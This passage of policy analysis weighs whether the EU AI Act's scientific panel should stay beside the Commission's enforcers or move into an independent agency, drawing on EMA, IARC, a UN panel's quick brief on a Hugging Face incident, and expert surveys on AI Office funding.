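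Novelli and colleagues also warned that an agency might pursue aims that conflicted with the Commission's, become isolated from other EU bodies, or reduce its workload by declaring that anything except "pure AI" was someone else's job. Critics of EU agencies worry about democratic legitimacy too. Research they cite suggests that agencies still deal mainly with their "parent" Commission departments, which would make both the danger of conflict and the gain in independence smaller than they look. This is partly why Novelli and colleagues prefer a mixture of Commission and agency work.

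They also recommend considering a merger of the scientific panel with the Advisory Forum, whose members include companies, so that technical and social questions could be discussed together. This fits the older agencies' experience less well, because it would put industry representatives inside the body that is supposed to give independent scientific advice. The panel could avoid this by hearing people with industry ties only as witnesses, as EMA and IARC do.

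The main argument for keeping experts alongside the enforcer is speed. The AI panel, for example, contributed to the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas a new agency would need legislation, premises and staff before it could offer anything similar. Even moving an existing group can interrupt its work. When the device panels' secretariat moved from the Commission to EMA, no new opinions appeared for four months, according to Medtech Insight's *Four Months And Ticking*.

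Supporters of the present arrangement can also point out that an agency would not fix a shortage of money. Ojanen and colleagues asked experts what would keep the AI Act useful as technology changed. Enough resources for the AI Office and national authorities ranked highest, and 84% of the 18 respondents rated them as important. The researchers did not ask whether those resources should go to an agency, but a badly funded agency would have the same trouble hiring engineers as a badly funded Commission office.

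The UN panel's experience weakens the argument that independence slows a panel down. Its secretariat does not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. It still published an unedited brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September, within three months of OpenAI's disclosure in July. The EU panel, which is much closer to the enforcer, had published no opinion on the incident by early November.

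The UN panel could work quickly partly because it had no company to sanction and no fine to defend in court. The EU panel's questions went into requests that carry legal penalties, an option the UN panel did not have. Independent scientists can evidently work fast outside an enforcement body, but they need its help to get documents a company does not want to share.
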